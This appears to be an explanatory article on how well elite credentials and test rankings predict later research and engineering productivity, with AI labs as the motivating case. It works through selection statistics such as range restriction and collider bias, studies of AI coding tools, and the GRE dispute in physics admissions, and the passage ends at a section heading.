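# Elite credentials, test rankings and productivity in AI research and engineering

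## What credentials, test ranks and productivity measure

An elite credential is a degree from a highly selective university, a prestigious doctorate or a major academic prize, used as a sign of ability. Many people at frontier AI labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) hold one. Briefly's *New ranking*, which summarises a chart of online professional profiles, puts Stanford first among the universities OpenAI's employees attended, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Labs also look at test ranks, which order people by their scores on set questions with known answers, as in a mathematics contest or a timed coding test. AI models are ranked in the same way on benchmarks. Researchers still disagree about whether credentials and test ranks identify the people who later do the most useful research or engineering.

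Much of the recent argument starts from *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science* by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025). They brought together data on 34,839 adult top performers in fields including science, music, chess and sport, and concluded that the stars of youth and the stars of adulthood are mostly different people. Top secondary-school students and later top university students, for instance, are nearly 90% different individuals. They also cite studies of more than 1.1 million people, mostly young or below the elite level, in which higher early performance generally went with better later performance. Both findings can be true of the same population, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

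### Four things in one credential

A degree from a famous university reflects prior selection, training, contacts and the university's name. The university admitted students who already had high marks, taught them and gave them the chance to meet useful contacts. Strebulaev, a professor at Stanford's business school who studies start-ups, points out that DoorDash's founders met at Stanford and that the seven founders of the data company Databricks came from a single Berkeley laboratory. Employers may also react to the university's name on a CV, regardless of the graduate's ability, training or contacts.

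In academic hiring, a prestigious doctorate may matter a good deal. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, cite several studies in which the prestige of new professors' doctorates, rather than their publications, drove where they got their first post. They add that newer and more complete data show that prestige alone doesn't explain placement. They also raise the possibility that strong departments both choose productive people and make them productive, which would make the effects of selection and training hard to separate.

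Two invented graduates show why the tangle matters. Ana and Ben have the same school marks and the same entrance score, and the same elite university admits them both. Ana goes. Ben's mother falls ill, so he enrols at the college down the road. Ten years later, graduates of the elite university complete six useful projects a year on average, and graduates of the local college complete four. The degree therefore predicts productivity: an employer who knew nothing else about the two should bet on Ana. What the degree causes depends on Ben. If Ben also completes six projects, the university added nothing to Ana's output, and the gap between the two groups came from whom each place admitted. If he completes four, then training, contacts or the label produced the whole gap. (One Ben would settle nothing, of course, since individuals vary for all sorts of reasons. Researchers need many Bens, and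 they are hard to find.)

An employer filling a post tomorrow can hire without knowing which explanation is true, but will sometimes pass over Ben. A student choosing a university needs to know, as does a lab deciding whether to train people itself.

*Global training and the collaborative structure of elite U.S. science* (2026) examines professors in the United States who earned their degrees abroad and are over-represented in elite science. Much of this over-representation is associated with working in research-intensive universities, high-output fields and large collaborations. The study is observational, so it cannot fully separate the effects of foreign training from the selection that brought these professors to the United States.

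### Correlation, predictive validity and base rate

Correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. Suppose five engineers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a hiring test. If they then finish 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 projects, in that order, r is 0.8. Two pairs of neighbours have swapped places, but the pattern is still clear. If they instead finish 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 projects, r is 0.3, and most people would see no pattern at a glance.

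A correlation of 0.3 between test scores and output is still useful in a large group. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people with above-median scores will also have above-median output, compared with 50 if there were no correlation and 67 if the correlation were 0.5.

Predictive validity is the correlation between a measure taken at selection and performance measured later. The delay matters because an employer that tests its current staff and compares their scores with their current ratings may partly be measuring what the job has taught them. Even with the delay, the employer sees the later performance only of the people it hired. Their scores are usually high and close together, which weakens the correlation (statisticians call this range restriction).

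Probably the easiest mistake to make about elite staff is to forget the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the whole population considered. Imagine a lab with 200 engineers, 160 of whom went to elite universities. The lab counts 50 of its engineers as outstanding, and 40 of those 50 are elite graduates. In this lab, an elite degree doesn't predict who is outstanding, because 25% of the elite graduates are (40 of 160) and so are 25% of the others (10 of 40). The 40 of 50 figure looks like strong evidence for the universities only if the base rate is ignored.

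In Strebulaev's figures, Harvard produces many company founders, but its odds of founding a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than a billion dollars, are 1.13 times the average. Stanford and MIT do well on both the number of founders and the odds, a combination Strebulaev describes as rare.

### Stand-ins for productivity

Productivity means useful output per person and time. "Useful" is the hard word, and every study replaces it with something easier to count.

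The usual proxy for a researcher's productivity is the number of papers they publish, but counting papers takes some care. Way and colleagues matched about 200,000 publications to 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada, and found that their database held only about 55% of the relevant papers from the 1980s, compared with more than 85% by 2011. Professors had also come to publish more each year, so the team had to convert older output into 2011 equivalents before comparing them. The adjusted counts still gave every paper equal weight, regardless of its influence.

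The timing of the count also matters. Only about a fifth of those professors had the textbook career, in which output climbs quickly to an early peak and then slowly declines, so counts at year five and year fifteen could rank the same people quite differently.

Studies of AI talent often count papers at one conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) treats authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as elite talent. In 2025 the conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors. This measure includes minor co-authors but leaves out researchers whose employers keep their work secret. Google ranked first among institutions in the 2022 edition and Peking University ranked first in the 2025 edition, but author counts alone can't show whether a company lost good researchers or let them publish less.

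Citations give more weight to papers that other researchers use, but they take years to build up and favour large fields and well-known names. Prizes recognise work that experts admire, but they arrive late and almost nobody wins one. A prize such as the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, is an outcome for anyone studying mathematicians' careers but a credential for the winner's next employer. Jacob Tsimerman won the medal in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*).

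Engineers' productivity is commonly estimated from code changes, software releases, ratings and pay. Supervisors can rate only what they notice, and people's ratings of themselves can be worse. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes a trial by the research organisation METR in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Pay data are available for almost every job. Güllich and colleagues use pay as a substitute measure because fields such as brain surgery have no youth performance to compare with later work. But pay also depends on bargaining, location and how rich the employer is.

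### A doubling of code, and what came of it

Two 2026 studies of programmers who adopted AI tools show how much findings about productivity can depend on the measure used. Both measure output at several points, from typing code to releasing a product, but neither compares elite graduates with anyone else.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the shared code. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

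It is less clear how much of that increase came from AI. Before they adopted the tools, early adopters were already more prolific than their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations. Comparing users with non-users would therefore have credited the tools with an existing difference, as in the Ana problem. To avoid this, He and colleagues compared each developer with that developer's own past, net of changes among colleagues in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The remaining increase reached everyone at once, and it is not possible to tell from the data whether AI caused it.

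The evidence suggests that the developers did more work rather than splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat. But the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The official count does not measure any of this. It also leaves out design, meetings and mentoring, so an engineer who spends a week rescuing a colleague's project may get no credit for it. He et al. accept that their checks do not show what the added code is worth, and they cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

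In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated the effects of AI tools at later stages of the work, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted the tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The estimated effects shrink at every step towards a finished product.

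| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The figure for releases excludes the most autonomous tools, which cannot release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to the steps that people still do by hand, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or users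 may not have found them yet; the data fit either explanation.

The study has no direct measure of software quality, and it leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which is what an AI lab's engineers build for its researchers. These gaps matter for AI labs, but the caution about productivity measures still applies. If a company found that its elite graduates submitted twice as many pull requests as everyone else, it would not know whether they shipped twice as much, or whether anybody wanted what they shipped.

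### Predicting the average and predicting the extreme

Research output is also very unequal. In Way and colleagues' data, about 20% of computer science professors wrote roughly half of all the papers. In a department of ten professors and 100 papers, that would mean two professors with 25 papers each and eight with about six, so the average of ten would not be typical of either group. Professors have already passed several rounds of selection, so the spread among everyone who starts a doctorate is presumably wider. But senior professors often sign papers that their students largely wrote, so some of the inequality may reflect the size of a professor's research group more than the professor's ability.

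With output this lopsided, a lab that wants 500 reliable engineers faces a different forecasting problem from a lab that wants the three people who will find the next big idea. Take the modest test from before, with r of 0.3 and bell curves on both sides. Around the middle it raises the chance of above-median output from 50 in 100 to 60. At the far end, consider the top 1% of scorers. About six in 100 of them will be in the top 1% for output, where chance alone would give one. The test has multiplied the odds nearly sixfold, and 94 of the 100 still miss. An enthusiast and a sceptic could each quote half of that result and be right. (Real output has a longer tail than a bell curve, but the calculation uses only people's ranks, so a long tail does not by itself change it.)

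*The European research elite* (2025), a study of highly productive academics in 11 countries, reports that the factors associated with higher output in general differ in important ways from those associated with membership of the top group. Characteristics of the institution mattered relatively little for the top group, which the study presents as possible support for the "sacred spark" theory that some researchers have a stronger inner drive wherever they work.

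Güllich and colleagues report that early performance correlates negatively with adult performance across the highest adult levels. The very best tended to do worse when young than the people who ended up just below them. This may reflect how talent develops, but it may also be partly due to collider bias, a false or distorted association that appears when researchers study only people who passed a selection that both measures influence.

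## How selection distorts the link between scores and success

### Why the early best and the later best are mostly different people

Three numbers measure how much an early top group and a later top group coincide. The forward share is the share of early top performers who later become top performers. The backward share is the share of later top performers who were also early top performers. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them.

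Suppose a country picks 50 promising young physicists and, twenty years later, lists its 40 best. Ten people are on both lists. The forward share p is 10 of 50, or 20%, and the backward share q is 10 of 40, or 25%. The two lists contain 80 different names between them, so the overlap is 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The same answer comes straight from the two shares:

overlap = 1 / (1/p + 1/q − 1)

Here that is 1 / (5 + 4 − 1), or one eighth. Güllich and colleagues use an equivalent formula to get their figure of "nearly 90%" different individuals.

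Whether 90% is high depends on what a good predictor would give. In a group of 10,000 people whose early scores and later output both follow a bell curve, the top 1% on each measure is 100 people. Because the two top groups are the same size, the share of top early scorers who later reach the top 1% for output equals the share of top producers who had top 1% early scores.

| Correlation between early score and later output | Forward share | Overlap | Different people |
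|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 3% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 37% | 63% |

(Own calculation, for a top-1% cutoff on both measures.)

A correlation of 0.6 between a test and output many years later would be a strong result, but 90% of the later top group would still be people who were not among the early top scorers. Very few human measurements taken that far apart have a correlation of 0.9, and even then 46 of the 100 early top scorers would miss the later top group.

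At a correlation of 0.6, 19 of the 100 early top scorers end up among the 100 later top performers, about 19 times the 1% chance of a person picked at random. The other 81 places go to the remaining 9,900 people, whose chances average only about 0.8%, because there are so many of them. About 65 of the 100 later top performers, including those 19, had early scores in the top tenth, and only two or three had scored below average (own calculation).

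Even when early scores and later output are correlated, the person with the highest score rarely has the highest output. Output also depends on health, persistence, the choice of problem and luck, and the top scorer is not especially likely to have the best of those. If the correlation is 0.6, people who score three standard deviations above average (roughly one person in 740 scores that high) end up on average 1.8 standard deviations above average for output. About one in four of them reaches the top 1% for output, which starts at 2.33 standard deviations above average.

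An employer that recruits only the top 1% of scorers will get 19 of the 100 future top performers among its 100 recruits and miss the other 81. If it recruits the top 10% instead, it will get about 65 of them, but among 1,000 recruits.

The percentages also depend on the cutoff, so two studies could find identical correlations and report very different figures. With the same correlation of 0.6 but a top-tenth cutoff on both measures, the forward share is 39% and the overlap is 24%.

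Unequal group sizes limit how much two groups can overlap. A top 1% and a top 5% can overlap by at most 20%, even if every member of the smaller group belongs to the larger one, because the larger group has five times as many members. Güllich and colleagues compare groups of these sizes, the top 1% of childhood test scorers and the top 5% of earners. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected overlap between two such groups is about 3% (own calculation).

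All these figures are based on the assumption that scores and success follow bell curves and are as tightly linked at the top as in the middle. With real measures, the link at the top may be weaker or stronger than that, and we can only find out which from data.

### When everyone left has a high score

The table describes a whole population, but an employer can observe only its own recruits. The physicist Alexander Small explains the resulting range restriction with an example from sport in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017). A researcher who studied only college students of the usual age would find that age had little to do with athletic performance, even though toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than twenty-year-olds.

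The size of the effect follows from a formula. Let r be the correlation among all applicants, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among the people hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. The correlation among the people hired is then

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

The numerator is the variation in output that the score still explains, and it shrinks as the scores bunch together. The term 1 − r² is the variation that the score never explained. Hiring on the score leaves that variation unchanged, so the score explains a smaller share of the differences in output among the people hired.

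Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among applicants and a lab hires the top tenth by score. The spread of scores among recruits is 41% of the spread among applicants (u = 0.41), so the correlation among recruits falls to about 0.23. It would be 0.33 if the lab hired the top half and 0.18 if it hired the top 1% (own calculation).

An extra point on the test still goes with the same extra output, and the recruits produce on average 0.88 standard deviations more than the typical applicant. But a manager who plotted the recruits' scores against their performance would see no clear pattern and might well propose scrapping the test.

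Researchers who study hiring often reverse the formula to estimate the correlation among applicants. The estimate is reliable only if output rises with the score in a straight line, the scatter around the line is constant, and the employer selected on the score. The correction can also be very large. The Graduate Record Examination, or GRE, is a standardised test that many American graduate schools have used to select students. In *GRE and Undergraduate GPA as Predictors*, a study of veterinary students, undergraduate grades and GRE scores together explain up to 84% of the variance in veterinary school grades and 92% of the variance in licensing-exam scores after correction. That leaves little room for effort, illness or a bad day, so the correction is probably too large.

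### How hiring can make two strengths look opposed

Employers seldom hire on one measure alone. Imagine a lab with 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a high test score and 200 have a strong portfolio of past work. Scores and portfolios are unrelated, so 40 people have both. The lab hires anyone with a high score or a strong portfolio.

| | Strong portfolio | Weak portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 40 hired | 160 hired |
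| Low score | 160 hired | 640 rejected |

(Invented figures.)

Among the applicants, 20% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers have a strong portfolio. Among the 360 people hired, 20% of high scorers and 100% of low scorers have one. Someone who saw only the staff could conclude that people who do well on tests are worse at building things. The correlation between the two strengths is zero among the applicants and −0.8 among the staff (own calculation). This distortion is called collider bias, and hiring is the collider because both the score and the portfolio influence it.

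Selection also distorts comparisons of performance. Suppose an engineer with neither a high score nor a strong portfolio finishes two useful projects a year, and each of these strengths adds two more. Among all applicants, high scorers would average 4.4 projects and low scorers 2.4. Among the staff, the averages would be 4.4 and 4.0, because every low scorer who was hired has a strong portfolio, so a real advantage of two projects would appear to be only 0.4. If a strong portfolio added three projects instead of two, high scorers on the staff would average 4.6 and low scorers 5.0, and a high score would appear to reduce output (own calculation).

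Small simulated a more realistic version of this. Each student had two traits, such as a test score and research experience. Each trait accounted for a quarter of the variation in later performance, and chance accounted for the other half. Committees admitted 23% of the students, roughly the proportion of American physics graduates who went on to a doctorate at the time. Small found that the correlations between traits and performance among admitted students depended as much on how the committees chose as on the traits' actual effects. When committees gave the traits the wrong weights, a useful trait could even correlate negatively with performance.

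If two unrelated traits each correlate at 0.5 with performance, and a committee admits the top tenth on the sum of the two, each trait's correlation with performance falls to about 0.14 among the people admitted (own calculation). Selecting on the score alone lowered it only to 0.23.

Stories about successful people with low scores have the same problem. Critics of the GRE had pointed to astronomers who won competitive fellowships despite poor results on its physics test. Small replies that we should expect such people if performance depends on several qualities, because a student admitted with a low score usually has some other strength to make up for it. Their success is evidence that scores aren't the only thing that matters, but few people had claimed they were.

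Collider bias is somewhat weaker at the very top. *The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything* simulates 180 pupils whose intelligence and diligence correlate at about 0.35, and sorts them into six classes by results. In the middle-ranked classes, the cleverer pupils are the lazier ones. The pattern fades in the top class because no higher class takes the pupils who are both clever and diligent. A frontier lab may be in a similar position, but the bias doesn't disappear there. If an employer hires the top tenth of people on the sum of two traits that correlate at 0.35 in the population, those traits correlate at about −0.48 among the people it hires (own calculation).

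Güllich and colleagues deny that range restriction explains their negative correlations between early and adult performance among the very best. They are right that range restriction on its own would only weaken a positive correlation, but collider bias can make it negative.

### The GRE and the physics doctorate

A dispute among American physicists involves nearly all of these problems in real data. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, analysed the records of 3,962 students who started physics doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2010, about 13% of everyone who did so. The records included undergraduate grades, scores on the quantitative, verbal and physics GRE tests, and whether the student finished. The team estimated how the odds of finishing changed with each measure, controlling for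 the other measures, gender, race, citizenship and the doctoral programme's rank, grouped into three tiers.

Undergraduate grades predicted completion in all four groups studied (all students, Americans, American women and American men). The quantitative test predicted it in two groups, and the verbal and physics tests predicted it in none. For Americans, the modeled probability of finishing was only 7% higher at the 90th percentile of physics scores than at the 10th. The paper's full title includes the claim that the usual criteria "fail to predict doctoral completion".

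Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, objected in a comment, *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019). *Science Advances*, which had published the original, published the comment in 2020. The objections are not all equally strong.

Admission to a highly ranked programme depends on test scores, but also on things missing from the data, such as letters of recommendation and research experience. A student with low scores in a top programme has probably impressed the committee in some other way. When the analysts compare students within a tier, they are therefore comparing low scorers who have strengths the data don't show with high scorers who may not.

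Weissman also objected to the way the model separates the tests. The quantitative and physics scores correlate at about 0.5. A model that contains both measures only what each adds to the other, so both can look weak even if they predict well together. A department that drops the GRE loses both scores, and Weissman calculated that the resulting loss of predictive power would be more than four times its standard error, far more than chance would be likely to produce.

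For American students, the physics test's coefficient was not statistically significant, at 0.005 per percentile point with a standard error of 0.003. Over a difference of 80 percentile points, that implies odds of finishing about 1.5 times as high, with a 95% range from 0.9 to 2.4 (own calculation from the rounded figures). The data are compatible with a useless test and also with a more than twofold difference in odds, so it would have been fair to summarize the physics result as inconclusive.

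#### The authors' reply

Miller's team answered the charge of collider bias in *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”* (2020). They replaced the tiers with a model that allowed for differences between individual programmes. The physics coefficient hardly changed, at 0.0058 with a standard error of 0.0031, and they concluded that including rank had not biased their results.

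However, this check doesn't work. The new model measures each student's physics score against the average of the student's own programme, so it compares students within single programmes, which are narrower groups than tiers. If selection into a tier creates the bias, selection into one programme should create at least as much.

Their answer on the related tests is better, but incomplete. By their figures, the overlap between the tests widened the physics test's standard error by about 31% among American students, which is tolerable. But a department also needs to know what it would lose by dropping both tests, and another table in the reply comes closer to showing this. It compares models on a scale that rewards accuracy and penalises extra variables, with lower values better. Miller and colleagues treat a gap of six or more as substantial. For all students, the model with grades and no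 GRE scores is 7.6 worse than the published model. For Americans, the best model uses the average of the quantitative and physics scores, and the model with grades alone is 3.8 worse. Grades alone do best only among American women, a group of 402.

The two sides are partly talking about different tests when they discuss range restriction. The reply shows that physics scores were about as spread out among enrolled Americans as among all American physicists who took the test, so range restriction can't have hidden much there. Scores on the quantitative test were more restricted. The middle half of American test-takers covered 25 percentile points, while the middle half of the enrolled students covered 12. The reply puts the enrolled students' range at about two-thirds of the full range, but the figures in its table are nearer to half.

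#### A second round

In *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA*, Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2021) reanalysed the data for 1,955 American students from 19 of the programmes. Miller and Zwickl had been part of the original team, and they and Verostek again concluded that undergraduate grades were the most useful measure. The unadjusted correlations with finishing the doctorate support this less clearly, at 0.15 for undergraduate grades, 0.15 for the quantitative test and 0.14 for the physics test. Graduate school grades had a correlation of 0.43, but admissions committees cannot know those in advance.

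If the quantitative scores of enrolled students are about half as spread out as those of test-takers, a correlation of 0.15 between scores and finishing among enrolled students would correspond to about 0.3 among test-takers (own calculation, using the formula for range restriction). This estimate is rough because finishing is a yes-or-no outcome and many students had nearly perfect quantitative scores.

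Weissman (2021), in *Invalid Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research*, found that the estimated effects on completion were larger when the new analysis left out the tiers, by a factor of 1.7 for undergraduate grades, 1.6 for the quantitative test and 1.2 for the physics test. Collider bias would produce this difference, but so would highly ranked programmes taking better students and then helping them to finish, with more money or better supervision. In that case, leaving out the tiers attributes some of the programmes' effect to the scores. Miller and colleagues had made this argument in their reply, and Weissman accepts that some bias of this kind probably remains. The true effect may well lie between the two sets of estimates.

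Weissman also found a problem in how the analysts handled missing data. Several hundred students lacked undergraduate grades or physics scores, and the analysts filled the gaps with estimates based on the other admissions measures but not on how the students later did. Leaving out the outcome weakens the measured correlation, even though including it can seem like cheating. For example, if a quarter of the scores are missing at random and the analyst fills them with plausible values unrelated to the outcome, that quarter of the sample shows no relationship and the overall correlation drops to 75% of its true size. When Verostek and colleagues repeated the analysis with graduate grades included in the estimates, both the quantitative and the physics test became statistically significant predictors of completion.

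With both corrections, Weissman estimates that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the two tests combined, with the same undergraduate grades, about triples the odds of finishing, which would raise a 60% chance to about 82%. The equivalent change in undergraduate grades multiplies the odds by about 4.5. These numbers are rough because Weissman read some of them off enlarged graphs and combined results from slightly different samples and models. By these estimates, grades predict finishing better than tests do among Americans, as Miller's team had said from the start.

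#### How much of the original finding survives

The evidence does not support the claim that the GRE fails to predict completion. Small (2020) reached the same view in a letter to *Physics Today*, *The usefulness of GRE scores*, writing that the study does not show that the scores lack predictive power and that nobody should cite it uncritically. The evidence does support a narrower finding that, among students already admitted to a physics doctorate, any one of these measures only weakly predicts who finishes, and plenty of low scorers graduate.

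The same caution applies to other studies that found no link. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* cites a study in which men who left science and engineering doctorates had higher average quantitative scores than men who finished, 742 against 723 on a scale that ran to 800. All of the students were at four leading state universities and almost none had a low score, so the result can't be extended to applicants with low scores.

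Range restriction cannot explain some of the evidence against test scores. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, followed biomedical students at Vanderbilt University whose scores ran from the 1st to the 91st percentile. The programme, which recruited students from underrepresented groups, collected the scores but ignored them in admissions. Sealy and colleagues found no association between the scores and success in the doctorate. A single programme in another field can't overturn the physics results, and its staff chose students carefully by other means. Still, it shows that a low score need not disqualify an applicant when selectors have other information to judge by.

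The objection that the tests keep some groups out holds whether or not the scores predict success. About a quarter of physics programmes published a minimum score of around 700 on the physics test. Miller and colleagues report that women were 20% of American test-takers but only 11% of those who scored above that minimum. Yet Verostek and colleagues found that women earned the same graduate grades as men, despite a median physics test score 18 percentile points lower. Weissman agrees that the tests underpredict women's results, but would adjust the scores for gender rather than stop using them.

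Finishing a doctorate is also very different from doing good research, so these numbers don't transfer to an AI lab, though the statistical problem does. A lab that compares its engineers' old test scores with their current ratings has the same gaps in its data as a physics department. Its gaps are probably worse, because it hires a small fraction of its applicants and weighs interviews and referrals that it may never record as numbers. To find out how well its test predicts performance, it would have to hire some people who failed it. Miller and colleagues opposed a randomised trial of GRE-based admissions, partly because the programmes that volunteered would not be typical. A lab that wanted to know only about its own test would not have that problem, but it would have to employ everyone the trial selected.

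## Are top students and later top performers the same people?

The GRE dispute covers only the doctoral years, while Güllich and colleagues look at much longer periods of people's lives. They conclude first that early stars and later stars are mostly different people. This is correct, but early success could still be an excellent predictor of later success. Their second conclusion, that the very best adults started more slowly than those just below them, would be more surprising, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

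The review's 19 datasets cover 34,839 adults, but that total is a slightly misleading measure of the evidence. The largest dataset covers 20,040 scientists with at least 20 papers, 4,377 film directors and 2,016 artists. Güllich and colleagues use it only to examine what people worked on around their most successful years. A scientist with 20 papers is an established academic but usually not a world-class one. The comparison between chess players who reached the world's top three and those who peaked between fourth and tenth includes only 24 people.

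### Athletes, forwards and backwards

The best data come from sport, where Güllich's team had already pooled two kinds of study. Forward studies, with 29,690 athletes in total, measured how many teenagers who had competed at international junior championships later competed at that level as seniors. Backward studies, with 20,696, examined the junior records of senior internationals.

Of the international juniors, 82% did not reach the senior international level. Of the senior internationals, 72% had not reached the junior one. That makes the forward share 18% and the backward share 28%, and the overlap formula turns these into about 12%, hence "nearly 90%" different people. (The two kinds of study sampled different athletes, so the result is an estimate for sport in general and not a count of any one group.)

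Both shares leave out the many young athletes who never reached either level. Güllich and colleagues include them in seven samples covering 1.8 million athletes, in which the odds of becoming a senior international were 49 times as high for international juniors as for everyone else. Combining that odds ratio with the 82% gives a picture of 100,000 young athletes.

| | Became senior internationals | Did not |
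|---|---|---|
| 1,000 international juniors | 180 | 820 |
| 99,000 other young athletes | 440 | 98,560 |

(Own calculation, assuming that 1% of young athletes are international juniors. The true share is somewhat lower.)

In this table, 440 of the 620 senior internationals, or 71%, had not been junior internationals. Of the people who reached at least one of the two levels, nearly 90% reached only one. Yet 18% of the junior internationals became senior internationals, against 0.44% of the others, so they were about 40 times as likely to do so. (Güllich and colleagues write "49 times as likely", but 49 is the ratio of the odds, which is larger than the ratio of the probabilities.) If early and later performance both followed bell curves, their correlation would have to be nearly 0.7 to produce these numbers. That is a very strong link over so many years, although it partly reflects the hobbyists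 in the sample, who were never likely to reach either level.

It is therefore odd that Güllich and colleagues conclude that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for finding people with long-term potential. An academy that gave 100 places to international juniors would end up with about 18 senior internationals. If it gave them to 100 other young athletes at random, it would usually end up with none. Their point is that selecting international juniors misses most future senior internationals, but any group of 100 would miss nearly all of them. They suggest looking instead for young people with above-average results and experience in several disciplines. That might work better, but they don't report what share of such people reach the top, so nobody can compare the two rules.

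In chess, the top young players and the top adults are also nearly 90% different, though the samples are far smaller. The forward sample is 77 players who ranked in the world's top ten for their age group when under 14, and the backward sample is 26 players who ranked in the adult top ten between 2015 and 2024.

### What counts as a top student

For anyone hiring graduates, the academic comparisons matter more than the sporting ones. They are also where the labels fit the data least well.

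In the comparison of school with university, which gave the figure of about 90%, the "top university students" are everyone in a British sample who graduated from a university in the Russell Group, an association of 24 leading universities. The comparison ignores how well students did at university, so it counts Russell Group graduates who barely passed and excludes even the best graduates of other universities. The figure therefore depends on how many of the top 6.7% of school-leavers graduated from a Russell Group university.

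It looks doubtful even as a measure of that. The sample comes from a study of people born in a single week of 1970. In *Schooling and unequal outcomes in youth and adulthood*, Sullivan, Green and colleagues chart how various factors affected those people's odds of getting a degree or an elite degree, on a scale that runs to six. The effect of having three or more A levels (the exams that English pupils take at 18) at grades A to C exceeded that. An overlap of 10% implies an odds ratio of only about four (own calculation). The two figures involve different comparisons, but the gap suggests that the top 6.7% is a crude measure of school results.

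Wired-Gov's *Degree subject matters more than university status* (2018) uses "elite schools" to mean around 100 fee-paying schools reviewed by *Tatler*, a magazine for affluent readers, so attending one is an even weaker measure of ability. Their pupils had almost three times the odds of a top salary at 42 compared with state-school pupils with similar exam results and test scores. Measured academic performance therefore doesn't explain much of the link between these schools and pay. Parents' money and contacts are obvious possible explanations.

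For American universities, Güllich and colleagues use income data that Weinstein (2022) analysed in *The Great Recession and the Widening Income Gap*. The data cover everyone who enrolled at a university, so the "top graduates" of elite universities include people who dropped out.

The table compares the four results with what chance would produce. In every row, the later group is about 5% of the population, so about 5% of the early group would reach it if membership in the two groups were unrelated.

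| Early group | Later group | Different people, as reported | Different people, if unrelated | Fewest possible | Early group who reached the later one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 6.7% of school-leavers | Russell Group graduates | about 90% | 97% | 25% | 16% |
| *Tatler* school pupils (1%) | Top 5% of earners at 42 | 92% | 99% | 80% | 44% |
| Top 1% on tests at 12 | Top 5% of earners in their mid-30s | 99% | 99% | 80% | 3–9% |
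| First-tier US university students (5%) | Top 5% of earners in their late 20s | 85% | 97% | 0% | 26% |

(The last three columns are own calculations from rounded group sizes.)

The last column shows that 44% of pupils from an expensive British school became top earners, compared with 26% of students from an elite American university. The school looks like the worse predictor of high pay in the reported figures (92% different, against 85% for the university) because the *Tatler* group is too small to supply more than a fifth of the top earners. The 44% is uncertain. It would fall to about 32% if these pupils were 1.5% of their generation instead of 1%, but that is still six times what chance would give.

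The 99% is the only figure close to chance. Taken at face value, it means exceptionally able 12-year-olds were hardly more likely than anyone else to be in the top 5% of earners in their mid-30s. One reason for caution is that Güllich and colleagues cite US Census Bureau income tables for the backward share, both here and for the American universities. Those tables don't record childhood test scores or which university anyone attended, so the team must have inferred the backward shares, presumably from the forward shares and the size of the population.

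A second reason is that success is measured by pay. A 35-year-old mathematician who had proved several important theorems but earned an assistant professor's salary would probably count as a failure. In the British study, women had about a third of men's chance of a top salary, although similar proportions of women and men had degrees and choice of subject did not explain the gap. Sullivan points out in *Elite universities, fields of study and top salaries* that income does not necessarily reflect the value of a graduate's education to society.

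Employers' recruiting habits may also produce some of the link. Weinstein collected data on where 65 prestigious firms recruited and found that high-wage firms concentrated on elite universities during the recession that began in 2007. If firms with high salaries visit only some campuses, students there will earn more even if they are no better at the work. Pay then partly reflects the credential itself, so it is a poor test of whether the credential identifies productive people.

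Among British science, technology, engineering and mathematics graduates from around 1991, attending an elite university made little difference to the chance of very high pay after adjusting for school results, test scores and family background. With those adjustments, graduates in these subjects from both elite and other universities had about three times the odds of a top salary compared with non-graduates. For law, economics and management graduates of non-elite universities, the figure was 4.5 times. These results may not hold today, because far fewer people had degrees then and machine-learning researchers were not being offered millions.

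### Did the best adults start more slowly?

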